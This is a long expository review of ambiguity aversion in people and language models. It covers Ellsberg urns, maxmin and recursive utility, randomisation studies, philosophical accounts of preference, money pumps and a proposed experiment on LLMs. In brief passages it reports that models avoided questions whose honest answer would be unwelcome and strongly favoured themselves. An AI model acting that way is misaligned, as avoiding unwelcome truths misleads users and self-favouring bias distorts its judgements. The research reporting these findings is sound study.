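In people, unequal beliefs about the ambiguous states do not seem to explain much. Dembo and colleagues found that SEU did not fit their subjects' choices materially better when each subject could assign different probabilities to the two states. If ambiguity mainly confused people, their choices should also have been more erratic than under risk. They were about equally consistent, though a stable misunderstanding could still produce consistent choices.

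Beliefs can also be imprecise without leaning towards either colour. *Ambiguity Preferences Are Distinct from Beliefs About Risk* reports two experiments, with 53 and 298 participants. Participants sampled outcomes to learn what different colours paid, then chose between options of varying ambiguity. Those with more spread-out beliefs avoided ambiguous options more often. The paper concludes that avoidance often reflects imprecise beliefs rather than an inherent aversion to uncertainty.

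According to the paper, the problem with maxmin is that its range of probabilities combines the chooser's uncertainty about the urn with their caution. A chooser who considers 30 to 70 red balls may be unsure about the urn, unusually cautious, or both. The paper's preferred alternative, recursive expected utility, separates the two. The chooser works out the bet's expected utility for each possible mix of balls, passes each result through a curve, and averages the transformed values, weighting each by how likely that mix seems.

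Suppose the curve is a square root, utility is the chance of winning, and the chooser thinks the urn holds either 30 or 70 winning balls, with equal probability. The bet is then worth as much as a known chance of

((√0.3 + √0.7)/2)² ≈ 48%.

If the two possibilities are 10 and 90 winning balls, the value falls to 40%. If the curve is straight, the value is 50% in both cases. Less precise beliefs therefore lower the value only for a chooser whose curve bends, and the bend is an attitude to ambiguity. On this theory, the experiments help explain why some people avoid ambiguity more than others, but they do not show that people are not averse to it.

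### Learned habits

Even if a model learned its lean towards known odds from human writing, the lean could still be a preference, because people learn preferences too. A person's caution, for example, can come from upbringing. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly why larger models answer preference questions more like people do.

But this reply does not work for every explanation. Reciting the answer to one famous question is a learned habit that doesn't show how the model would choose in other bets. Avoiding better-informed opponents is a more general habit, but it depends on who knows the odds and should disappear when nobody does. Human feedback could also teach a model to give whichever answer sounds prudent. Chen raises a similar concern about people, who may take the known odds when the bets are otherwise equal because they think the experimenter expects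 it.

Chen points out that the distinction matters for policy, since governments should respect people's preferences but not their mistakes. Kuzmics and colleagues adopt Ellsberg's standard, that a preference is genuine if the chooser would make the same choice after careful reflection. At least some human ambiguity aversion meets that standard. In a 1974 study that Chen cites, 80% of subjects remained averse to ambiguity after hearing about the paradox.

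GPT-4 gave up one of its two Ellsberg choices when the prompt included a version of the sure-thing principle. The change is weak evidence that the original choice was a mistake, because a model may treat a principle in its prompt as an instruction. Kuzmics and colleagues avoided much of this problem by presenting an argument for each side and recommending neither.

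## Could random choice itself be what the chooser prefers?

A chooser who dislikes unknown odds can have a good reason to choose at random, so randomness can express a preference as well as hide or imitate one. People sometimes randomise on purpose, although much of the evidence comes from gambles with known odds. Language models randomise badly without a random number generator, so the variation in their answers to urn questions is unlikely to be deliberate.

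### How a coin removes ambiguity

Raiffa pointed out that someone who tosses a fair coin and bets on red after heads and on black after tails has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the unknown urn holds. He meant this as a criticism of ambiguity aversion, since the coin makes the unknown urn as good as the known one. But it also gives an ambiguity-averse chooser a reason to toss the coin. The maxmin chooser with the 30-to-70 range values a $100 bet on either colour at $30 but the coin bet at $50. Under subjective expected utility (SEU), a random mix of two bets is worth the average of the two, so it can never be better than both.

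Taking the coin does not prove ambiguity aversion, because an SEU chooser who thinks the colours are equally likely is indifferent between the coin and either colour. Kuzmics and colleagues report that very few subjects in three earlier experiments took the coin, and that more chose an option worse than the coin.

### Before or after the urn is filled

Saito (2014) points out in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* that the $50 valuation depends on which event the chooser considers first. If she starts with the colour of the ball, the coin gives her a 50% chance of winning whichever colour it is. If she starts with the coin, she holds an ambiguous bet worth $30 after either heads or tails, so the coin doesn't help her. Saito regards both views as legitimate and gives the first a weight δ (delta) between 0 and 1. The coin bet is then worth 50δ + 30(1 − δ) dollars.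 A chooser with a δ of 1 looks neutral towards ambiguity when she can pick the colour herself, but still avoids the unknown urn when the experimenter picks it.

The physical order can matter too. If someone fills the urn before the toss, the share of red balls is the same after heads and after tails. If the filling comes later, the mix could depend on how the coin landed, and the chance of winning becomes

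½·r₁ + ½·(1 − r₂),

where r₁ is the share of red after heads and r₂ the share after tails. In the worst case these are 30% and 70%, and the chance of winning is only 30%. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, build a theory on this distinction, in which randomising removes only the ambiguity that was settled before the chooser moved.

People seem to pay little attention to whether the randomization comes before or after the draw. *Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) used a known bag with one red chip and one blue, and an unknown bag with two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one. When subjects picked a colour and made a single choice of bag, about 50% took the known bag. Other subjects chose a bag for each colour, and a die decided which choice counted. Only 25% to 29% of them took the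 known bag for both colours. Rolling the die before or after the draw made no clear difference, and filling the bag after the roll did not restore the aversion.

Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects used the die as Raiffa's coin, since choosing the unknown bag for both colours guarantees a 50% chance of winning. Taken alone, the two shares could also come from noise, because someone who answers at random takes the known bag half of the time when asked once, and both times a quarter of the time when asked twice.

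Neither explanation fits the four large models that Bini and colleagues tested. The models chose the known urn for both colours in every run, whereas a chooser hedging in this way would have chosen the unknown urn both times.

### Do people randomise on purpose?

The main evidence that people can prefer to choose at random concerns risk. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave people the same choices between gambles three times. When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the subjects changed an answer at least once. When the repeats came in a row and subjects knew it, 71% still did. Some subjects (29%) paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide.

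Agranov and Ortoleva assume that a person's mood and information stay the same from one question to the next, and infer that people who change their answer when a question is repeated in a row do so deliberately. Most people who switched said they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. But if each decision involves its own random noise, consecutive answers can differ without any such intention.

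Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, favour noise as the explanation. They argue that people choose inconsistently mainly when two options are close in value. Nearly all the switching that Agranov and Ortoleva observed was in the pairs they called hard, which differed by at most $7.25 in expected value. The easy pairs differed by $15 to $60.

In a new experiment, 103 students chose between 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each. For each pair, they then picked one of five urns, which gave the first lottery a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance. If students had switched between lotteries in the repeated choices to get the mix they wanted, the share of times they chose the first lottery should match the chance they picked for it. The two matched in only 15% of the 945 cases in which a student picked a genuine mix (25, 50 or 75%).

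Exact agreement is a strict test, because four tosses of a fair coin give exactly two heads only 37.5% of the time. But students who drew at random from their preferred mix would have matched it in about 41% of cases. They would also have picked the same lottery all four times in about 25% of cases, but the real students did so in 61%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when offered an explicit way to do it. In a later experiment, when using a coin cost money, participants chose it only 4.5% of the time.

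A person who wants a mix should choose it when it is offered again. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, recruited 900 people to mix pairs of lotteries with known odds, then offered them a choice between their own mixture and one of the original lotteries. In the main version, only 14.8% of the usable answers put all or nearly all the weight on the mixture, fewer than the 18.2% that random answers would produce. About 76% leaned in the direction predicted by a noisy preference between the original lotteries, but random answers would do so 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

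Some participants may not have recognised their own mixtures. When Adeney told participants that one of the options was their earlier choice or a default chosen for them, the share who stuck with the mixture rose to 23.7%. Some people therefore do prefer to randomise, but this preference seems to explain much less of people's inconsistency under risk than noise does.

### Mixing because the options cannot be ranked

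People might also choose at random because they cannot say which option they prefer. Economists call such preferences incomplete. They differ from indifference, in which a person has compared the options and found them equally good.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, looked for incomplete preferences in bets with unclear odds. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. They gave a matching probability for each bet, either as one number or as an interval. If the computer then drew a known chance inside the interval, the student received the bet or the known chance with equal probability. A third question let them mix the two bets in any proportion.

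An interval could simply be a hedge, so the researchers worked out which intervals hedging cannot explain. Suppose a student reports 45% to 55% for both shapes. At the top of the interval, she accepts an even mix of "left is larger" and a known 55% chance in place of the 55% chance itself. She accepts the same mix with "right is larger". If she likes hedging and can rank all her options, combining the two mixes equally should also be at least as good as the 55% chance. But exactly one of the shapes is larger, so the combination wins with probability

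¼ × 100% + ½ × 55% = 52.5%.

She would have to like a 52.5% chance at least as much as a 55% chance.

Students gave at least one interval in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those rounds their answers broke rules of this kind. Maxmin fit the answers even less well, since it allows no intervals. Halevy and colleagues conclude that the students often could not rank the bets. They report checks against confusion, slips and unstable preferences, but their conclusion rests on ruling out other explanations. A questionnaire by Kuzmics and colleagues also suggests that ranking ambiguous bets is hard. The explanatory videos had made preferences less clear for 17% of people without the coin option, by their own report, compared with 3% of those who had it.

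The philosopher Isaac Levi applied a similar idea to Ellsberg's choices in *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg* (1986), arguing that expected utility need not rank the options. Suppose the bet is on red and the unknown urn may hold 30 to 70 red balls. The known urn is better if the unknown urn holds fewer than 50, and worse if it holds more. A chooser who refuses to settle on one probability cannot rank the two by expected utility and may take either. She then decides by a secondary rule, such as comparing the lowest expected payoffs, which are $50 for the known urn and $30 for the unknown one. The same reasoning applies to black, so she makes both Ellsberg choices even though her expected utilities don't rank the known urn higher for either color.

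*Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007) defends using sets of probabilities but notes that they only make Ellsberg's choices permissible. The secondary rule has to explain why someone makes those choices consistently.

Levi's account resembles the tie-breaking habit that could explain GPT-4's answers, but they predict different choices when the bets are slightly unequal. If the unknown urn's prize rises from $100 to $101, an indifferent chooser switches to it, but Levi's chooser may still take the known urn, because that is the better bet if the unknown urn holds only 30 red balls. Levi's account also doesn't require random choice, so it could apply to a model that takes the known urn every time.

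### Could token sampling be the coin?

Token sampling can have the same effect as Raiffa's coin. If a model must bet on a colour from the unknown urn and gives red and black a probability of 50% each, its bet has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. This is true even if the equal split is an accident of training. The sampling software is outside the model, just as a coin is outside the person who flips it. The randomization would count as deliberate only if the probabilities changed depending on whether randomizing was useful.

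Greedy decoding removes the hedge because the model then bets on the same colour every time. The prompt normally contains no information about the temperature, so a model that relied on sampling to randomise its bets could not determine whether they were actually random.

The draw must also be between the right options, and the two-urn experiments fixed the colour and asked the model to choose only the urn. If the maxmin chooser takes the known urn with probability q, the mix is worth 50q + 30(1 − q) dollars. This is highest when q is 1, so for this chooser a 70% share of known-urn answers would be a mistake rather than a hedge. Some more general theories of ambiguity aversion allow a gain from mixing the two urns.

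### Whether models mix when it pays

Joshua Foster, one of the economists who ran the portfolio experiment, tested language models for deliberate randomisation in *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026). The six models he tested are newer than those in the urn experiments, and their tasks involved an opponent or stated probabilities instead of an ambiguous urn.

In the game, Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. Column earns two units for Top-Right or Bottom-Left and one unit otherwise. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. These are equal only when p is ½, so in equilibrium Row must choose Top and Bottom with equal probability. Row earns k units for Top-Left, two for Bottom-Right and one otherwise, but k does not affect Row's equilibrium mix. If Column expects Top and plays Right, Row earns one unit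 by always choosing Top and 1.5 on average by mixing evenly.

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8 and varied the labels and the order of the options. With reasoning on and k at 8, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, similar to the 96% of people who chose it in an earlier experiment. When k was 2, the models chose Top in close to 50% of replies overall, but only because Foster had balanced the order of the options. Gemma 4 chose the first option in all 1,440 of its replies as Row.

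Foster read 48 replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 playing as Column. In every one, the model calculated the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. Playing one action is not necessarily a mistake in a game played once, since the opponent may be unable to predict it.

That explanation does not apply to the other task, in which the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter the rest of the time. Each request was a separate conversation, with 480 replies per probability for the three open models and 120 for the others. With reasoning on, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. When told to choose a particular letter with a probability of 50%, GPT-6 Luna chose it 84% of the time. Higher temperatures did not bring any of the open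 models to the requested probabilities.

Foster then offered a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1.

| Model | Average error without the tool | Average error with it | Used it in the game, k = 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points | Nearly always |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (k = 8 only) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
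| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |

The errors come from the task with stated probabilities. The errors that remained when the models used the tool are about what chance would produce in samples of this size. In the game, however, an informed opponent could still have gained about 4% to 14% against four of the models. Only Haiku and Luna mixed their choices well enough to leave an opponent no detectable gain.

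Models can therefore randomise on purpose when they have a suitable tool and choose to use it. A model that cannot produce an even split by sampling when the prompt asks for one is unlikely to hedge usefully unasked. If a model with a randomising tool did hedge against an unknown urn, the evidence would be a request for a random number and a rule linking that number to a colour.

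## When does a pattern of choices count as a preference?

Philosophers of economics give two main answers. On the behavioural account, a preference is just a consistent pattern in someone's choices, so a language model that reliably chose known odds over unknown ones would have one. On the mental account, a preference is a state that produces choices together with beliefs, and the same choices could come from a belief about the urn instead of a dislike of unknown odds.

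The case for ascribing a preference to a model has four premises:

1. The model's choices show a lean towards known odds.
2. The lean persists across random draws, wordings and tasks.
3. The lean predicts choices that nobody has yet observed.
4. Any chooser whose lean persists and predicts in this way has a preference, in the sense economists need.

If all four are true, the model has a preference for known odds.

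### A lean towards what?

When a model picks the known urn most of the time, the pattern could reflect the urn's stated odds, its being listed first in some experiments, or its being the typical human answer to a famous problem.

Describing an option wrongly leads to wrong predictions. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that she prefers wasabi will probably be wrong about what she eats next. The example comes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) proposes two rules for describing options. The description must fit what the chooser believes about the option and include any perceived feature that changes the choice.

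Under these rules, a model that always takes the first option has a consistent preference for whatever comes first. To claim that a model prefers known odds, a researcher has to show that its answers follow the odds when the order, labels and colours change.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (2026), the philosophers Adam Elga and Johan Gustafsson do not count choosers as ambiguity-averse if they favour known odds only to break a tie. The three urn experiments on models never made the known odds the worse bet, so by this standard they showed a tendency to choose the known urn but have not yet shown ambiguity aversion.

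It is also debatable whether a hypothetical bet reveals a preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. In one experiment, the choice was between alphabetising a list and alphabetising one twice as long. They argue that answers about imaginary situations are only stated preferences, because the answers have no consequences. No model in the urn experiments received $100 or faced a real draw, so those answers would also count only as stated preferences. This standard may be too strict, since Ellsberg deliberately used hypothetical problems to give people time to think.

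### How much persistence, and what kind of prediction?

A pattern of choices can easily persist across random draws, as even a bias towards the letter A does. It is much harder for a pattern to persist across wordings, and many models' choices change with the wording or the order of the options.

Such a failure may mean that the preference is narrow rather than absent. Elga and Gustafsson describe a patient choosing among three medical procedures. One has a known 50% chance of success. The other two are new, and the patient knows only that exactly one of them would work. Someone who dislikes ambiguity in general should favour the established procedure, just as they favour the known urn. A model that avoided unknown urns but did not favour the established procedure might still have a preference about urns, though a hospital could learn little from it about how the model would choose treatments.

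Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of task, and they found several that most or all of their models shared. For example, models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. If a model would otherwise choose equally between two questions, this effect would reduce its choice of the one with the unwelcome answer to about 14%. Several models also had large position biases, which the researchers estimated separately and removed.

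Prediction has the same weakness as persistence, because a position bias also makes new choices predictable. It is more informative when the new choices differ in kind from the old ones. Beck discusses another of Thoma's examples, a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. Someone who has watched her only on ordinary mornings could fit every observation by giving coffee a higher utility than tea, but would wrongly predict coffee on the day of a meeting. Similarly, researchers who have offered a model only equally good bets have not seen what it does when the unknown urn is the better bet.

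### Preference as a summary of choices

Whether persistence and prediction are enough for a preference depends on what a preference is. The behavioural account grew out of a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted to remove utility from economics because nobody could measure it. He tried to derive the theory of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of consistent choices. On the behavioural account, the utility function summarises the choices but does not cause them.

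In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) defends a version of this view. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and economists can apply decision theory to all these choices without knowing which process produced them. Researchers have also applied it successfully to rats, pigeons and non-human primates. Thoma concludes that the theory covers every consistent chooser, whatever its psychology. She does not discuss language models, but her reasoning does not exclude them.

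She also argues that the preferences in economic models are too specific to be ordinary mental states. To describe the coffee drinker's choices as consistent, an economist has to rank options such as "coffee on a morning with no important meeting", and people rarely form attitudes that detailed before they choose. A behavioural account of a language model would need similar detail. If a model took the known urn only when the prompt listed it first, the account would have to treat "known urn, listed first" and "known urn, listed second" as separate options.

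A common objection is that this account makes explanations circular. If preferring the known urn just means choosing it, a model's preference cannot explain its choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection relies on the wrong view of explanation, and argues that a theory explains by bringing many separate facts under one pattern. On her view, ascribing a preference to a model would explain its urn choices if the same pattern also covered its choices among medical procedures and investments, but not if the ascription only restated one answer.

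### Preference as a mental state

Critics of the behavioural account argue that people's choices do not always match their preferences. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1977 that people sometimes act on a commitment, such as a promise, even when they would be better off doing something else. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferring one option to another means judging it better after considering everything relevant. This judgement leads to a choice only together with beliefs, as Sam's mistake about the wasabi illustrates.

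Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons. Nobody sees an electron directly, but physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. They argue that economists should likewise accept that beliefs and preferences exist, because the best theories of economic choice require them. Dietrich and List are functionalists, meaning they identify a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. On this view, a belief represents how things are and a preference directs action.

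A language model could in principle have states that play these roles. The comparison with electrons supports attributing such states to the model only if the best theory of its behaviour includes preferences. A theory that treats its choices as noisy imitation of human text might predict them equally well.

Dietrich and List distinguish the claim that choices are economists' only evidence of preferences from the behavioural account, which holds that preferences are nothing more than choices. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, just as archaeologists learn about past societies from pots without equating the two. Dietrich and List reject both claims, since what people say and what happens in their brains can also be evidence.

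Researchers have plenty of evidence besides a language model's choices, because they can examine and alter the activations of any model whose weights they have. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act when asking whether language models have beliefs and desires. In an urn experiment, researchers could look for an internal signal of whether the prompt states the odds, then test whether changing that signal changes the model's choice. Tak and colleagues altered activations in an urn experiment, but they changed a representation of sadness, not ambiguity.

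Some philosophers doubt that models evaluate options at all. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) argues that if these models think, they probably think purely by association. A model might then avoid the unknown urn because words such as "unknown" often appear near warnings. This would be a consistent tendency, but not the all-things-considered judgement that Hausman requires for a preference.

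### The two accounts applied to the urns

The accounts give different verdicts on most of the explanations for a steady lean.

| Why the model takes the known urn | Behavioural account | Mental account |
|---|---|---|
| It dislikes unknown odds enough to accept a slightly worse chance | Preference for known odds | Preference for known odds |
| It suspects that someone rigged the unknown urn | Preference for the known urn | Preference for winning, combined with a suspicion |
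| It has memorised the answer to Ellsberg's problem | Preference limited to prompts like that problem | No preference about odds |
| It always takes the first option | Preference for whatever comes first | No preference about odds |

Thoma's rules for describing options change how a behavioural account treats suspicion. If the description has to fit the chooser's beliefs, a model that suspects rigging is choosing between a fair bet and a rigged one, so we can't infer its attitude to ambiguity from its choice. Thoma accepts that economists need to know this much about beliefs, but maintains that preferences are still patterns of choice. Beck replies that Thoma's rules depend on more than beliefs, because a feature belongs in the description only if it affects the choice, and the obvious reason it would is that the chooser cares about it.

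Beck also argues that the mental account keeps most of the advantages of the behavioural one. A functionalist can attribute a preference without knowing the mechanism behind it, and doing so still rules out some mechanisms. For example, saying that a model dislikes unknown odds implies that its answers do not come from a habit of picking the first option.

### Why choices alone do not fix beliefs and preferences

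Two choosers with different beliefs and attitudes can make the same choices between the urns. The maxmin chooser with the 30-to-70 range is unsure of the mix and cautious. A suspicious chooser follows subjective expected utility (SEU) but expects the unknown urn to hold only 30 balls of whichever colour pays. Whether the bet is on red or black, both take the known urn when it holds more than 30 winning balls and the unknown urn when it holds fewer. Both have a matching probability of 30%, so even measuring it precisely would not tell them apart.

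The problem arises within SEU as well. Suppose someone values a bet that pays $100 on red at $30. She may think red has a 30% chance and value the prize in full, or she may think red has a 60% chance but value the prize half as much when red comes up. Savage's theory yields a single set of probabilities because it assumes that a prize is worth the same to her however the world turns out. That assumption is reasonable for money and coloured balls, but her choices don't reveal whether it is true.

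One solution is to measure beliefs separately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then estimate which losses would best explain the decision given those probabilities. This works only if the model uses the stated probabilities when it chooses, and Zheng's investment experiment found that models' choices can shift while their stated probabilities stay the same. Ambiguity makes the method harder to apply because a maxmin chooser holds a range of probabilities. If she answers "50%" for red, an analysis that treats this as her only estimate will miss that range.

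### Whose preference would it be?

In the claim "the model prefers known odds", "the model" could mean the weights, a character the model plays, one line of reasoning or the whole distribution of answers.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same in every conversation, but they can produce a cautious adviser or a reckless gambler depending on the prompt. If a tendency disappears when the prompt assigns a different character, it belongs to the weights only in the sense that they can produce it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found in 72 experiments on eight models that the models strongly favoured themselves, but that a model given a false identity favoured that identity instead. That preference followed the assigned character rather than the weights, although nobody has shown that attitudes to ambiguity do the same.

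Whether a character can have preferences is disputed. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a lasting character is an illusion, partly because different data centres may process successive steps of one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, not inside any one copy of the software. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail. On this view, a character has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it is the efficient way to predict a conversation. Keeling and Street argue only that this is plausible, and leave open whether Dennett is right.

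Dennett's test also suggests how much evidence we would need to say that a model prefers known odds. If the model picks the urn with known odds in one prompt, "it prefers known odds" is no shorter than a record of the answer. The description becomes useful when it summarizes the model's choices across hundreds of different bets.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each quasi-agent is tied to the memory of one conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the alternatives he considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and a virtual copy spread over several machines.

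If Chalmers is right, asking about red and black in separate prompts, as is usually advised, is like asking one person about red and another about black. The two answers come from two quasi-agents, and neither has contradicted SEU.

The test can still work despite this objection if the lean is strong enough. Suppose a model takes the known urn in nearly every new conversation, whichever colour pays. Each conversation starts from the same weights, so a quasi-agent that took the known urn when red paid would almost certainly have taken it when black paid, and it has both dispositions even though it has shown only one. If the model takes the known urn only 70% of the time for each colour, this inference fails, because nothing links the red answer in one conversation to the black answer in another.

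The reasoning in a single run is the closest thing in a model to a person thinking a choice through. It can include a comparison of the urns and a reason for the choice, but it ends with one answer, and another run may give a different reason. A random utility model describes the distribution of answers across runs, which is stable and measurable. But if that distribution combines several firm and conflicting attitudes, it may not match the attitude behind any single answer.

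What should count as a preference depends on the purpose of the question. A company that uses a model to recommend investments needs to know the distribution of answers under its own prompt. Someone who wants to know whether a model has interests that deserve respect needs to know what, if anything, has those interests. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of such an entity, including around the instance, the model or the persona.

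### Does incoherence disqualify a chooser?

Failing a test of subjective expected utility (SEU) is not evidence against ambiguity aversion, because ambiguity aversion violates SEU by definition. Other inconsistencies matter more, especially on the behavioural account. Thoma notes that even the least demanding theories require strict preferences to be transitive, so no single ranking can summarise choices that form a cycle. A mental account can still allow for a ranking obscured by noise or mistaken beliefs, but evidence for that ranking must then come from something other than the choices.

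A model can have preferences even if its choices include a few cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, just as a person can. Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models.

### Can ambiguity aversion lead to a sure loss?

Elga and Gustafsson argue, contrary to Ellsberg's claim, that ambiguity-averse people throw money away. They use a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to give up, for no gain, what she could have kept for free.

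Suppose someone prefers the known urn for a bet on red and also for a bet on black. One ball comes out of each urn, and she may learn whether the balls match in colour, but not what the colours are.

If the balls match, a bet on red pays the same from either urn, so she no longer has a reason to favour the known one. If they do not match, a bet on red from the unknown urn wins exactly when the ball from the known urn is black, so comparing the urns for a bet on red is the same as comparing black with red in the known urn. If she thinks black is at least as good a bet as red, she no longer prefers the known urn for red. If she thinks red is better, she likewise no longer prefers the known urn for black. So for at least one colour, she prefers the known urn now but can foresee that she will stop preferring it whatever she learns.

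The maxmin chooser with the 30-to-70 range shows how this costs money. Let p be the share of red balls in the unknown urn. After learning that the balls match, the chance that both are red is

½·p / (½·p + ½·(1 − p)) = p.

If they do not match, the chance that the known urn's ball is red is 1 − p. Both p and 1 − p range from 30% to 70%, so learning whether they match makes the known bet as ambiguous as the unknown one.

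| Bet on red | Value before the news | Value after either piece of news |
|---|---|---|
| Known urn, $1 fee | $49 | $29 |
| Known urn, $2 fee | $48 | Not offered |
| Unknown urn, no fee | $30 | $30 |

She starts with the known bet and a $1 fee. She can pay another dollar to avoid hearing the news. If she refuses, she hears it and may then switch to the unknown urn without a fee. She can foresee that she would switch, because $30 is more than $29. Refusing therefore means ending up with a bet she now values at $30, so she pays the extra dollar and keeps a bet worth $48. But she could have kept the $49 bet by turning down every offer, so she has lost a dollar whatever colour the balls are.

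People who do not plan ahead lose in a different way. Someone who starts with the unknown bet will pay $1 to exchange it for the known one. After the news, she will switch back to the unknown bet if a 50-cent fee replaces the $1 fee. She then has her original bet and 50 cents less.

Earlier money pumps worked only against particular theories of ambiguity aversion or particular ways of planning. Elga and Gustafsson assume less. Their chooser can rank all her options consistently, cares about even small penalties, and ignores possibilities she has learned are false. They do not assume the sure-thing principle, which people who make Ellsberg's choices already reject.

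The best-known reply is resolute choice. A resolute chooser decides at the start to keep the known bet and sticks to that plan after the news, even though she would then prefer to switch. She therefore has no reason to pay to avoid the news, and she loses nothing. Critics doubt that it is rational to follow a plan one no longer prefers. Another reply denies that open-ended exploitability proves irrationality. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that their conclusion needs an answer to this objection, as well as a proof that suitable choosers without ambiguity aversion are safe from such pumps. Their argument does not cover Levi's chooser, who cannot rank the urns by expected utility, but Gustafsson has a separate money pump for incomplete preferences.

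Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it shows that ambiguity aversion is irrational, not that it isn't a preference. The pump works because the chooser reliably prefers the known urn at the start. Wang and colleagues warn that AI systems without stable preferences could be exploited in a similar way, but stability alone would not protect an ambiguity-averse model. The pump also works only if the chooser carries its bet from one offer to the next. A model can do this within a single conversation but not across the separate prompts of a typical urn experiment.

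## What experiment would tell a preference from noise?

A researcher can separate a preference from noise by making the known urn worse, a few balls at a time, until the model switches to the unknown one. An ambiguity-averse model should keep choosing the known urn when it holds somewhat fewer than 50 winning balls out of 100. It should switch at about the same point whichever colour pays, whichever option comes first and however the question is worded. Pure sampling noise produces no switching point, and a tie-breaking habit produces a switch at 50 winning balls. Nobody has run the whole experiment on a language model, although several studies have carried out parts of it.

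### Setting up the questions

The model gets each prompt in a fresh conversation and is asked to choose one of two urns. Each urn holds 100 balls, each either red or black, and both urns pay the same prize. The prompt states the number of winning balls in the known urn but not in the unknown one. Red wins in half of the prompts and black in the other half. *Decision under ambiguity* (2012) gave 122 students paired choices of this kind, with hypothetical gains and losses of three sizes. It concluded that students who took the known odds in both choices held probabilities that did not add up to 1.

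The known urn comes first in half of the prompts and second in the other half. Within each group, half of the prompts label it A and half label it B, which makes four layouts. This separates the effect of order from the effect of label, which mirrored menus can't do because they change order and label together.

The experiment also needs many wordings, say 30. Some can stay close to Ellsberg's urns and vary how they describe the missing information, such as "unspecified", "unrecorded" or "not known to anyone". Others should drop urns and colours. For example, the model might choose between two sacks of bulbs, one with 45 tulips and 55 lilies and the other with a mix that nobody wrote down, and be paid if the bulb it draws grows into a tulip. If the aversion appears only with urns, the model may be recalling a famous problem.

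To reduce suspicion, the prompt should explain who filled the unknown urn. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) describes human experiments in which a member of the research team completed the partly specified urns without knowing what anyone had bet. A prompt can include that detail, but it should leave out that the team member assigned the missing balls at random. If each ball is equally likely to be red or black, the chance of drawing either color from the unknown urn is known to be 50%.

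A control condition uses the same prompt but adds that the second urn holds 50 balls of each colour. In a similar control, Dembo and colleagues told their human subjects that all three states had a probability of 1/3. The model should then switch at 50 balls. If it still switches at 42, the cause is something other than missing odds, such as the way the prompt describes the second urn.

### Finding the matching probability

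The switching point, written as a chance of winning, is the model's matching probability, m. If p is the chance of winning with the known urn, the simplest formula for the model's choices is

P(known) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(p − m)/T)),

where T is the temperature and k measures how strongly the scores respond to the odds. With k = 40, each extra winning ball in the known urn adds 0.4 to its lead in score. Suppose m is 0.42. At p = 0.45 the lead is 40 × 0.03 = 1.2, so the model takes the known urn 77% of the time at temperature 1 and 92% of the time at temperature 0.5.

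| Winning balls in the known urn | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 40 | 31% | 17% | 0% |
| 42 | 50% | 50% | near-tie |
| 45 | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| 50 | 96% | 99.8% | 100% |

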